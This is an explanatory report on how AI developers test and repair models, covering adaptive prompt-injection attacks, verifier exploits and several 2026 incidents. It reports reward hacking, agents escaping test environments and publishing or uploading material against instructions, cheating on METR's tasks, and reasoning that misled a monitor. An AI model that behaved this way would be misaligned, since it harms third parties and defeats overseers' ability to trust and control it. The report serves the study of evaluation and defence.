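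Developers need a shared definition of how much an informed tester should know, or they will mean different things by the term. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a usable one. Its adaptive attacker knows how the defence works, including its prompts and its rules for deciding what to block, but can't see the model's weights, and gets up to 10 rounds to revise each attack. Its non-adaptive attacker doesn't know the defence and uses a fixed attack. Automated testers may also need to be rewarded for trying new attacks, or they may repeat one trick in every round.

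Testers need to pair the over-refusal check with a check on harmful requests. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* includes Microsoft's figures for an older model, Phi-2, which refused only 0.4% of harmless prompts. This was a far lower rate than any Phi-3 model's, but Phi-2 also refused only 1.5% of harmful prompts. At the other extreme, a model that refused every prompt would block all attacks but be useless.

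Systems that act for a user can fail by asking permission so often that people stop reading the requests. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) therefore proposes recording how often a defence asks the user to approve an action, and comparing how much useful work the system completes with and without the defence.

### Why a reused test set misleads

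Developers often try several repairs, keep the one with the best score, adjust it and test again. The winning score is then partly luck, even if no test prompt enters the training data. Luck also contributed to the best score among the roughly 150 methods in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

Suppose a developer tests 20 candidate repairs on 200 prompts, and each repair has a true failure rate of 12% on fresh variants. Chance alone would give the measured rates a standard deviation of about 2.3 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the lowest of the 20 measured rates will average about 7.7%, so a developer who picks that repair would report a failure rate of about 8% instead of 12%. A reserve set of prompts used only to test the chosen repair would give 12% on average.

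The reserve set works as a reserve only while the people making the repair learn nothing from it. If they read the failures and adjust the training in response, those prompts become development data. The developer can keep them as regression tests but needs new prompts for the next reserve set.

Test prompts can also leak into training data, especially if they are public. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the known limits of benchmarks. It also warns that heavy reliance on leaderboards can produce models tuned to the test, and that scores can keep rising after they stop reflecting real improvement.

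The choice of attacks can raise a measured success rate as easily as lower it. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes a month-long contest in which people sent 1.8 million prompt injections to agents built on 22 models. Just over 60,000 succeeded, or about 3%. The organisers then built a benchmark from the contest's data, and its attacks succeeded nearly 100% of the time on every agent they tested. The 3% includes the contestants' failed attempts, while the benchmark concentrates on attacks that work. A developer could quickly lower the benchmark's success rate by training on it, but that wouldn't show how the model would do in another contest.

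### A hacker, a fixer and a solver

*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) shows how much several of these precautions help in practice. It studies benchmarks that give an AI agent a computing task and check the result with a program called the verifier. An agent can sometimes satisfy the verifier without doing the task. The researchers looked for such exploits and then tried to block them automatically. They were repairing verifiers rather than models, but they too had to ask whether a repair covers more than the reported case.

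The researchers first had three leading models try to cheat on 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks, without seeing the verifiers' code. The models succeeded on 323 tasks (16%), with 3,632 successful exploits in total. The researchers checked the first 49 of these tasks by hand and found no false alarms.

Similar exploits, such as reading the answer from an unprotected file or replacing a system program with a fake, kept turning up in different tasks and benchmarks. Zhong and colleagues don't report how often this happened. The 100 tasks they used from KernelBench, which asks agents to write fast code for graphics chips, all share one verifier, so a trick that fools its timer works on every task.

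Many tasks had several independent loopholes, so a single patch was not enough to fix them. In one task, agents had to set up a virtual display. They passed it by installing empty packages with the right names, by running a dummy process, or by replacing the program that reports the display's settings. A patch that checks whether this program is genuine leaves the other two methods open.

The researchers therefore built a loop with three roles. A hacker looks for an exploit, a fixer patches the verifier, and a solver attempts the task honestly to check that the patched verifier still accepts real solutions. Each task went through up to ten rounds of attack and repair. The hacker could read the verifier's code, and fixers could share patches across tasks.

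Zhong and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash as both hacker and fixer. To see whether its patches would stop a stronger attacker, they tested the patches against Gemini 3.1 Pro and, on KernelBench, Claude Opus 4.7. Some attacks followed exploits that others had published, and the models generated the rest.

| Benchmark and attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench, published exploits (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 62% | 0% |
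| KernelBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro's own attacks | 76% | 0% |
| KernelBench, Claude Opus 4.7's own attacks | 61% | 0% |
| Terminal Bench, published exploits (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 50% | 39% |
| Terminal Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro's own attacks | 39% | 17% |

The KernelBench zeros are impressive, but each model made only 49 attacks of its own, so the rule of three puts the upper bound on the success rate at about 6%. The stronger models also had no chance to adapt, because the researchers collected the attacks once and scored the same ones against every version of the verifier. They argue that this is fair because an agent under evaluation never sees the verifier or its verdict. That holds for a single evaluation, but an agent in reinforcement learning does get feedback, since its reward depends on which exploits work.

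On Terminal Bench, which has more varied tasks, the patches helped much less. Gemini 3.1 Pro tried three times to exploit each of 77 tasks, and it succeeded at least once on 56% of them before the repairs and 30% after. (If each attempt after the repairs had independently succeeded at the average rate of 17%, the second figure would have been 42%.) At least one of eight published exploits, all devised by people, still worked on 92% of the repaired tasks. Zhong and colleagues say that some of these exploits take creative leaps that current agents miss.

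The hacker's results depended heavily on whether it knew the defence. In one comparison on KernelBench, the hacker couldn't read the verifier's code and fixers couldn't share patches. The hacker ran out of exploits in the second round, and the loop classified the verifier as robust. But 52% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's attempts at published exploits still worked, and Claude's own attacks succeeded exactly as often as before any repair.

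The study also shows that a verifier can look secure because it rejects honest solutions along with attacks. On KernelBench, the researchers saved time by checking fixes with one standard solution instead of the solver. That solution didn't submit code the way the task instructions recommend, so the check didn't detect that the fixer had blocked the recommended method along with the exploits. After five rounds, the verifier accepted only 5% of the published exploits and none of Gemini's own attacks, but it also rejected every honest solution. When the researchers relaxed the excessive checks in that version, 41% of the published exploits and 61% of Gemini's own attacks worked again. From the eighth round on, the relaxed verifier stopped every attack and accepted at least 92% of honest solutions.

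The fixer found the problem by itself in round 11, and acceptance of Gemini's honest solutions rose to 94%. Then it copied in patches from other tasks, which overwrote the correction, and acceptance fell back to zero. A regression test with one honest solution of the usual kind would have caught this. On Terminal Bench, where a model did play the solver in every round, the share of honest solutions accepted still fell from 76.1% to 65.2%.

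### Fixed attacks and adaptive testers

Several groups have tested the same defences with both fixed and adaptive attacks and got very different results. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Most of the 12 had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of the 12.

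Two of the defences change the prompt, one by marking which text to trust and the other by repeating the user's request. Against these defences, the success rate of a benchmark's fixed attacks was as low as 1%, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Another defence, MetaSecAlign, trains the model on examples of attacks. The success rate against it rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. PIGuard, the most resistant of the four filters in the study, still let through 71% of adaptive attacks.

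The MELON defence gives a rough idea of how much inside knowledge helps an attacker. MELON runs the model a second time with a different request and compares the two runs. An automated attacker that knew nothing about this design succeeded 76% of the time, and one with full knowledge of it succeeded 95% of the time. In this case, most of the attacker's success came from being able to keep searching. But a developer that kept the design secret from testers would have underestimated the success rate by 19 percentage points, which is a good reason to tell testers how a repair works.

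Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 people. On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, the contestants between them succeeded in every case, while an automated search succeeded in 69%. A repair can therefore withstand an automated search and still have weaknesses that people will find. The result doesn't show that one tester is better than one program, because hundreds of people together may well have put in more effort.

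These tests check whether anyone can break a defence, with little limit on computing power. The researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to work against each defence, and they warn against ranking the defences by the results. A filter that a determined attacker can beat may still stop casual attackers, and the researchers call such filters useful but limited.

Later comparisons also found that adaptive attacks succeed more often than fixed ones, though the size of the gap varies. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) retested several of the same defences, including PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign. Fixed attacks had low success rates against them, while adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time. The adaptive tests covered only 40 cases, so a rate of 50% could be off by about 15 points either way. Those cases were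 also picked from ones where the model was vulnerable, so the results are weak evidence about ordinary cases.

*Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) includes an undefended system in its comparison, which makes its result easier to interpret. One adaptive jailbreak method succeeded 98% of the time with no defence, 97.9% with Meta's Llama Guard 3 filter and 93.4% with a defence called SafeHarbor, so neither defence did much to stop it. Both this paper and the one with 40 cases propose their own defence, which creates an incentive to show that others fail. But Nasr and colleagues had no defence to promote, and they found the largest gaps of the three papers.

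Adaptive tests are harder to use as a before-and-after measure because the attacks change with the model. If testers spend an afternoon on the old chatbot and a week on the repaired one, the repair will look worse than it is. A fair comparison requires attackers of equal skill, with the same knowledge and the same number of tries on each version. If testers eventually break both, the success rates no longer distinguish them, and the developer has to compare the effort each took. If a team needed two hours to get the old chatbot to accept a false claim and forty hours for the new one, that is good evidence that the repair had some effect.

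## When developers have changed their testing

A retest shows whether one repair worked. Changing the tests for every later model is a separate decision, which developers have publicly described in only a few cases. The questions for each case are what the developer already knew, what triggered the change, how the tests changed, and whether a later document shows the new test in use.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

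On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Users soon posted examples. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) reports that the model praised an absurd business idea and supported a user's decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

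According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and the company's published rules for its models discourage it. Researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of OpenAI's pre-release checks, none of which measured sycophancy.

OpenAI also has expert testers who spend time with each candidate model and judge how it behaves. Some worried about the new version's tone and style, and some said it felt slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. The automated tests looked good, and so did an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small group of users given the new version with those of other users. OpenAI decided to launch the model because the users who tried it liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

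The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault. The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes helped weaken the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The company's A/B tests measure those same ratings, along with users' preferences and how much they use the product, so a model that has learned to please users will do well in them. A larger A/B test would only have measured more precisely how much users liked being agreed with. Training and testing overlapped in much the same way in Meta's MART experiment.

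OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It also promised to consider blocking a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, including hallucination, deception, reliability and personality, even if A/B results were good and the only evidence of a problem was a rough measurement or testers' impressions. Until then, its launch-blocking evaluations had mostly covered harm by malicious users, and it had used hallucination and deception tests more to track progress than to stop releases.

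The promise about blocking launches is the more important one, because a rule that lets testers' doubts hold up a release could also catch faults that nobody has written a test for, not just sycophancy. The promise is harder to check from outside, though, because outsiders can see that a sycophancy test exists but not how much weight managers gave to testers' doubts.

In July 2025, Georgetown Law wrote that outsiders couldn't tell whether OpenAI had done what it promised, since the company had published only general summaries and had not arranged independent verification. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, published the next month, reported a sycophancy score of 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model and 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o, where lower is better. These scores show that OpenAI tests for sycophancy, but not that a bad score would have stopped the launch.

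Better evidence on that point came in September 2026, when OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its most capable model. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the newsletter writer thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more prone to going ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools when this might be unsafe. Deception was on OpenAI's 2025 list of behaviours that could block a launch, so the decision is consistent with the promise. But it came sixteen months later, after OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems, and that alone could have made the company stricter.

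A public failure led OpenAI to add the new sycophancy test. Earlier discussions and the testers' doubts had not been enough. OpenAI's remark that the related research had not "yet" reached the release process suggests that some such test might have come eventually, so the failure probably determined when OpenAI added it.

### Replacing a test that every model passes

Developers also change tests that have become too easy. Before a release, OpenAI checks whether a model will produce disallowed content, such as hate speech or advice on committing crimes. OpenAI explained in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that its recent models performed almost perfectly on the standard set of requests, so the set "no longer provides a useful signal" of small changes in safety. The company introduced a harder set, Production Benchmarks, and said it planned to stop publishing the old one.

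Both sets cover several languages. The new one consists largely of long conversations modelled on real use. A language model grades the replies, and the score is the share that it doesn't judge unsafe. For the categories that appear in both sets, the scores were:

| Category | ChatGPT Agent, old set | ChatGPT Agent, new set | OpenAI o3, new set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 1.000 | 0.826 | 0.739 |
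| Violent crime | 1.000 | 0.933 | 0.838 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 1.000 | 0.854 | 0.779 |
| Self-harm | 1.000 | 0.908–0.947 | 0.866–0.894 |
| Personal data | 0.988–0.996 | 0.932 | 0.925 |

Across all categories, ChatGPT Agent scored between 0.988 and 1.000 on the old set and between 0.803 and 0.989 on the new one, with its lowest score for threatening harassment. OpenAI ran both tests on the same model, so the lower scores don't mean the model had become less safe. OpenAI had deliberately made the new conversations harder. For that reason, the scores also don't show how often the model fails in daily use, even though the conversations resemble real ones.

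The new set can distinguish between models that looked equal on the old one. OpenAI describes ChatGPT Agent and o3, an earlier model, as level on the old set. On the new set, ChatGPT Agent did better in all 11 categories, and its average failure rate was about 10%, compared with about 18% for o3. A similar relative difference takes fewer prompts to detect when failure rates are higher. For the 95% interval for the difference to just exclude zero, a developer needs about 140 prompts per model if the failure rates are 10% and 18%, but about 5,700 if they are 0.2% and 0.4%.

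OpenAI says it made the change because the old test set was exhausted, and doesn't mention red teamers. The new scores appeared in the same document as the announcement, and the GPT-5 system card reported Production Benchmarks again three weeks later. This is the best-confirmed change of the published cases, but it had little to do with anyone finding a weakness repeatedly, since the old test had, if anything, stopped revealing weaknesses.

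The same system card also reports how well the agent resisted prompt injections when it used a visual browser. OpenAI based one of these evaluations on scenarios that red teamers had identified. The agent ignored the planted instructions in 95% of cases, compared with 82% and 89% for Operator, OpenAI's earlier browsing agent, running on two different models. In a related test, attacks tried to make the agent fetch sensitive information and send it out. The new agent resisted 67% of the time, compared with 75% for the better version of Operator.

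Here red-team findings became a test that OpenAI ran on successive products, and the results showed that one weakness had persisted and, by this measure, grown. OpenAI released the agent anyway. OpenAI notes that these figures describe the model alone, without the filters, confirmation requests and network restrictions around it. The test evidently informed the launch but could not block it by itself. OpenAI doesn't say whether red teamers had reported the scenarios more than once, so the effect of repetition is unclear, as it was in the encryption example from GPT-4.

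The card also includes a test that OpenAI kept despite near-perfect scores. It inserts known jailbreaks into harmful requests, and ChatGPT Agent scored between 0.987 and 0.996, about the same as o3. Yet AISI's work with OpenAI that summer uncovered new universal jailbreaks for biological misuse. The known-jailbreak test covers other harms, so the two results can't be compared directly, but a developer that relied on known jailbreaks alone would have seen little left to fix.

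### Reward hacking that outpaced its reviewers

The published case that comes closest to showing that repeated findings changed a process is about reward hacking during reinforcement learning, and it involves no outside testers. In reinforcement learning, a model practises on thousands of training environments, each a task with a rule for scoring the result.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces the problem to Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose tendency to reward hack the company didn't notice until late in training. Anthropic then built monitoring tools and extended them with each generation of models, from a handful of classifiers to an automated review of every environment. In February 2026 it discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after seeing new signs of the same behaviour. The model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned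 no reviewer, and adding excessive disclaimers to collect a reward meant to encourage honesty.

By that spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them. A person had to judge each one the monitors flagged, and staff could not filter or fix problems as fast as they arose. In April the company stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month. It rebuilt the software and the review process, flagged more than 10% of the environments, and required each repaired one to pass review again before it was reused.

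The same failure mode had returned in successive models, and Anthropic gives the growing backlog as a reason for the overhaul. But its own monitors had found the failures, and the overhaul changed how Anthropic checks its training tasks more than the tests a finished model must pass before release. Another reason for the overhaul was Anthropic's discovery that some runs had accidentally trained on the models' written reasoning, which can teach a model to hide its thinking. Under the new process, reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms and left flawed environments in training.

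### OpenAI's long-running model

Later in 2026, both companies changed their tests after AI agents went beyond the limits of their environments. At OpenAI, this began with an internal model designed to work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes unwanted behaviour that appeared during limited internal use and that the company's existing evaluations had missed. In one case, staff told the model to post its results only in the company's internal chat, but it got around the restrictions on outside access and published them in a public code repository. Earlier models had given up when they met such restrictions.

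OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new evaluations. It had designed its older tests for models that work for shorter periods, and many of its controls judged one action at a time. A long-running agent can take a series of steps that each look acceptable but add up to something no user would have approved. OpenAI therefore added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it. OpenAI also found that the model tended not to retain instructions during long sessions, and trained the model to retain them.

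Before restoring access, OpenAI reran a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. This was a regression test for the monitor, made harder because the model didn't always attempt the same misbehaviour the second time. OpenAI also claims that doing better on the new evaluations led to safer behaviour in real use, but it gives no figures.

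OpenAI says the evaluations came directly from incidents. No tester had looked for this weakness. The company found it because it had limited the model's use and was monitoring it, which is an argument for treating early internal use as a stage of testing.

### After the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI published that account on July 20, 2026, and reported that it had seen no serious circumvention since restoring access. The next day it disclosed the breach of Hugging Face. The two statements are compatible, because OpenAI's assurance was about internal use, where it had strengthened its protections. The breach was the next failure of the same general kind, but it happened during an evaluation.

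OpenAI's response went much further this time. It stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, and it assessed each kind of work before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It used the pause to attack and strengthen its own research environments. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer.

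OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

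The breach was only one reason for these changes. OpenAI also had early evidence that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its own risk framework, and it applied its strictest controls to that model. The breach explains why the company looked at its test environments when it did, but the model's capabilities could explain much of the strictness and might have led to similar controls without any breach.

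OpenAI checked the new monitoring by replaying the recorded Hugging Face incident. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their test environment, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI had built the monitoring with that incident in mind, so the replay has the same limits as any test on a reported example. The company had earlier tested its monitors in a similar way against jailbreaks that AISI had found.

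A harder test followed on September 20, when a model in training reached the live internet. OpenAI's monitoring flagged this new variant of the problem within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But the containment, which OpenAI had tightened only weeks earlier, failed. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI has since reported that it can halt the output of research models within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

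Eight days after the September incident, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A safety case is an organised argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases, and OpenAI described equally rigorous ones for AI as an aspiration.

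OpenAI's proposed guidelines would change both the tests and who can act on the results. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers should set thresholds that block further work and track whether models recognise that they are being tested. Developers should also have models from the training run attack the test environments, then close any gaps and have the models attack again. Several senior managers would review the safety case, and each could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. If nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time, the run would pause automatically. The guidelines cover only training, not later use of the model.

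By November, OpenAI said it had adopted some of these recommendations. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company had introduced safety cases, stopped training frontier models with live internet access, and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use and from there to release. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models now continuously try to reach the internet from inside the research systems, or to contact agents they should be isolated from. The company named the Hugging Face breach as the starting point and as proof that isolation alone was not enough.

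The same failure mode appeared in internal use, in an evaluation and then in training, and OpenAI's response grew from new evaluations for one model to reviews at every stage. The repetition mattered, but the failures were accidents. A red team returning to a known weakness might have produced the same sequence with less damage, and OpenAI's new continuous attacks on its own systems seem designed to do that.

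So far the confirmation comes from OpenAI itself. Apollo Research is one of the four outside assessors that OpenAI admitted in November. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo has a team of six working inside the company for four months and will publish two reports. Apollo will examine whether models were rewarded in training for working against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. The reports could provide independent evidence of whether the new monitoring works as described.

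### Anthropic's transcripts

Anthropic began reviewing its own evaluation transcripts on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. A letter to the company from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, argued that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The first review covered about 141,000 transcripts and found the three cases Anthropic published in July. It missed some transcripts, and in August, while gathering material for an independent review by METR, the company found a fourth case, from January.

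Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Automated checks picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The review found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. The company had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but for most it had only run automated checks on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

Anthropic based its changes on what it thought had gone wrong. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures. A testing partner had left internet access open by mistake, and Claude appeared to believe that the real systems were part of the exercise. Most of the new measures in Anthropic's August account concern its testing and training environments. The company paused its cyber evaluations and its riskier training environments, moved its riskiest internal cyber tests to stronger isolation,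 and built a classifier that blocks attempts to leave the test environment, ends the task and alerts a person.

It also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow new rules:

- Keep the test environment off the internet by default, and verify this before every evaluation.
- Have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real test begins.
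- Check that the task has a solution, because agents facing an impossible one often look for another way.
- State what is in scope, and phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access").
- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic throughout.

In the incidents, Claude was falsely told that it had no internet access, which may have led it to doubt whether the systems it found were real. Instructing the model to stay within stated limits avoids that problem but makes the test easier in one respect, since a model that follows such an instruction may not show the same restraint without it. A developer that applied only the new rules could therefore make its evaluations safer but learn less from them.

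Anthropic's later alignment assessment reached a less reassuring diagnosis, which led to different tests. Researchers replayed parts of the transcript from the most serious incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded malicious software to a public repository, and edited the evidence the model saw. Making it clearer that the environment was real barely changed the model's behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the incidents reflected recklessness in pursuit of a task and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify continuing.

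Earlier system cards had described milder forms of both. In one business simulation, for example, Claude Fable 5 described price fixing as unethical, then justified it and fixed prices. Anthropic had therefore published the weakness but had no test that would have warned of the incidents. It had never run a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real.

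The company has since made three simulated scenarios a standard part of its alignment testing before release. One is a hacking exercise whose only solution lies outside the permitted scope, another is a task that a model can't finish without testing the limits of its environment, and the third is a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack. The table gives the share of runs in which each model misbehaved:

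| Scenario | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible hacking exercise (severely harmful action) | 82% | 31% | 33% |
| Impossible task in a closed environment (attempt to leave) | 59% | 15% | 0% |
| Simplified Hugging Face attack | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A row of zeros could mean that the models are safe or that the test can't detect the problem. Anthropic could partly tell these apart because it also tested a variant of Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately trained in flawed environments. The variant carried out the attack in 38% of runs, so the test can at least detect the problem in a model trained that way.

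The other two rows are harder to interpret. An automated tester was trying to provoke misbehaviour, which probably raised the rates. In the hacking exercise, the models took severely harmful actions only after saying that the systems or people they were dealing with were fake, which was true because the exercise was a simulation. The test may therefore partly measure how models behave when they think nothing is at stake, and Anthropic is cautious about how far the results apply to the real world. The comparison between models is more useful than the rates themselves, and Mythos 5 did clearly worse than its successors in the first two scenarios.

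Anthropic also tested its monitors on the old incidents. The new classifier reliably caught the behaviour, but a separate monitor that reviews a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. The test showed that the model's bias could also mislead its monitor.

The weakness was already known, but Anthropic started its review only because of another company's accident, and it chose which tests to add based on its own incidents. The scores show that Anthropic runs these scenarios on new models, but it hasn't published a score at which it would hold back a release.

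### Outside evaluators

Outside testers had to change their practice too. In a cyber evaluation that began on July 25, AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards and gave agents internet access so that they could find tools as a human attacker would. Some agents went beyond the simulated network they were supposed to attack. OpenAI (2026) reports that two of the 19 events AISI identified involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another lab's models.

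AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on July 28. The institute stopped the related evaluations, isolated the machines and contained the activity within about an hour. It said a possible cause was that the instructions listed which systems the agents could attack but didn't explain how they could use the open internet. Anthropic's rule about stating the scope addresses the same gap. OpenAI announced a review of how it agrees on scope, internet access, monitoring and stopping conditions with outside testers.

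A second case came from Irregular, a security company that runs evaluations for OpenAI. Irregular had meant to keep its exercises offline, but a set-up mistake left them connected to the internet. It paused the evaluations, added safeguards, and told OpenAI that other labs' models had been involved in related incidents in the same environment. The models may well share a weakness, but someone counting incidents by developer could mistake these for independent discoveries of it, when they all occurred in the same faulty test.

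METR had a different problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated by exploiting METR's tests. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR reported the model's time horizon as 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it treated the attempts in which the model had cheated.

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at tasks of the same length. It succeeds honestly in 40, cheats in 30 and fails in 30. Its success rate is 40% if the evaluator counts the cheated attempts as failures, 57% if the evaluator leaves them out, and 70% if they count as successes. The horizon is the task length at which the success rate is 50%, so it would be shorter than these tasks if cheating counts as failure and longer under the other two methods. Because success usually declines gradually as tasks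 get longer, a moderate change in the success rate can change the horizon a lot. METR's highest figure is about 24 times its lowest.

None of these counts is simply correct, because counting cheating as failure assumes that the model couldn't have done those tasks honestly, and leaving the attempts out assumes that it would have done about as well on them as on the rest. METR published all three, so readers could see how much the result depended on that choice. A developer reporting on its own product would have been tempted to choose one figure. But METR can't retrain the model, and publishing three figures doesn't fix the tasks, which a later model could exploit in the same way.

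### The cases compared

The table sets the cases side by side. "Trigger" means the most likely reason for the change on the published evidence.

| Case | Known beforehand | Trigger | Change | Later confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o sycophancy (2025) | Staff had discussed the risk, and some testers felt the model was off | Public failure | Sycophancy evaluation; behaviour can block a launch | Scores in the GPT-5 system card; GPT-6.1 Astra held back in 2026 over other behaviour |
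| Production Benchmarks (2025) | Models scored close to 100% on the old set | Exhausted test set | Harder conversations with many turns | Scores in two system cards |
| Prompt-injection scenarios for ChatGPT Agent (2025) | Red teamers had identified them | Red teaming, with no sign of whether findings repeated | An evaluation based on the scenarios | Scores for two products in one system card |
| Anthropic's training environments (2026) | Reward hacking in successive models | Repeated internal findings, plus accidental training on reasoning | Month-long freeze and a rebuilt review | Anthropic's own account |
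| OpenAI's long-running model (2026) | Earlier models gave up at restrictions | Incidents in internal use | Evaluations based on the incidents; monitoring of whole sessions | Replay before OpenAI restored access |
| OpenAI after Hugging Face (2026) | Similar behaviour in internal use | Repeated incidents, plus Astra's expected cyber abilities | Wider monitoring, training offline, a safety review at each stage | OpenAI's November account; Apollo's reports still to come |
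| Anthropic's cyber evaluations (2026) | Milder forms in earlier system cards | OpenAI's disclosure, then Anthropic's own incidents | Three new scenarios, a blocking classifier, rules for partners | Published scores for newer models |
| METR and GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | The model had cheated during testing | Cheating that distorted the result | Three figures instead of one | The published figures |

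## Why repeated findings can leave testing unchanged

In most of those cases, developers added the new tests after a public failure or an accident. Testers' warnings alone rarely led to new tests, and they didn't in the case of OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update. Companies seldom publish what happened to warnings that changed nothing, so the best evidence comes from the testers.

### Interviews with red teamers in China

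For *Organization Matters* (November 2025), Bixuan Ren, EunJeong Cheon and Jianghui Li interviewed 17 people in China who test generative AI or work closely with testers. They recruited the first participants through LinkedIn, X, WeChat and Discord, then asked them to suggest others. Some participants worked inside technology companies, some for outsourcing firms or on government projects, and five were university researchers. The participants' average age was 26, and more than half had been red teaming for less than a year. Ren, Cheon and Li used the first two interviews to refine their questions. The other 15 lasted 46 minutes on average.

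Eleven participants said that red teaming started only after developers had built the software, and four said it sometimes started just before release. By then, fixing a fault in the basic design means redoing finished work and perhaps missing the launch date. One tester at an outsourcing firm said that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that the testers should let the blue team (the defenders) win to avoid trouble later.

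Another outsourced tester worked on a weather-prediction system. His team got the system to invent weather disasters, and managers at first liked the results enough to consider using them for publicity. The team also broke into the system and paused its sensors, exploiting a flaw that the defenders could not fix. The managers eventually became furious and ordered the attacks to stop. A team under this kind of pressure may never write up what it found, and if another team finds the same weakness a year later, nobody will know it is a repeat.

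Some testers could look only for faults that someone had already listed. One participant was on a team of four checking a bot that comments on social media posts. Each member monitored part of a keyword list, and the team never discussed anything beyond it. An outside risk management expert received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and companies that monitor online content, and wrote prompts to see whether the model would repeat any of them. Such a test could be repeated every year without revealing that a chatbot gives in to false claims.

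A tester at an e-commerce company said her employer was content to be the "second least" compliant in its industry because violations were common and regulators were unlikely to single the company out.

The testers also had little standing. On one government project, six junior red teamers faced seventeen senior engineers on the defending side. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns. An intern who sees an old weakness return can report it, but has little power to insist on a permanent test and may have left before the next version is ready.

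These interviews show that such pressures exist, but not how common they are. Participants suggested one another, so some of them may have described the same workplaces. The study covers organisations in China, while nearly all the published cases of changed testing come from American developers. The researchers also relied on what testers remembered and didn't follow any finding into the next version of a product. Their evidence explains how a repeated finding could leave testing unchanged, but it doesn't include a documented case of this happening.

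### "The engineers would have fixed it already"

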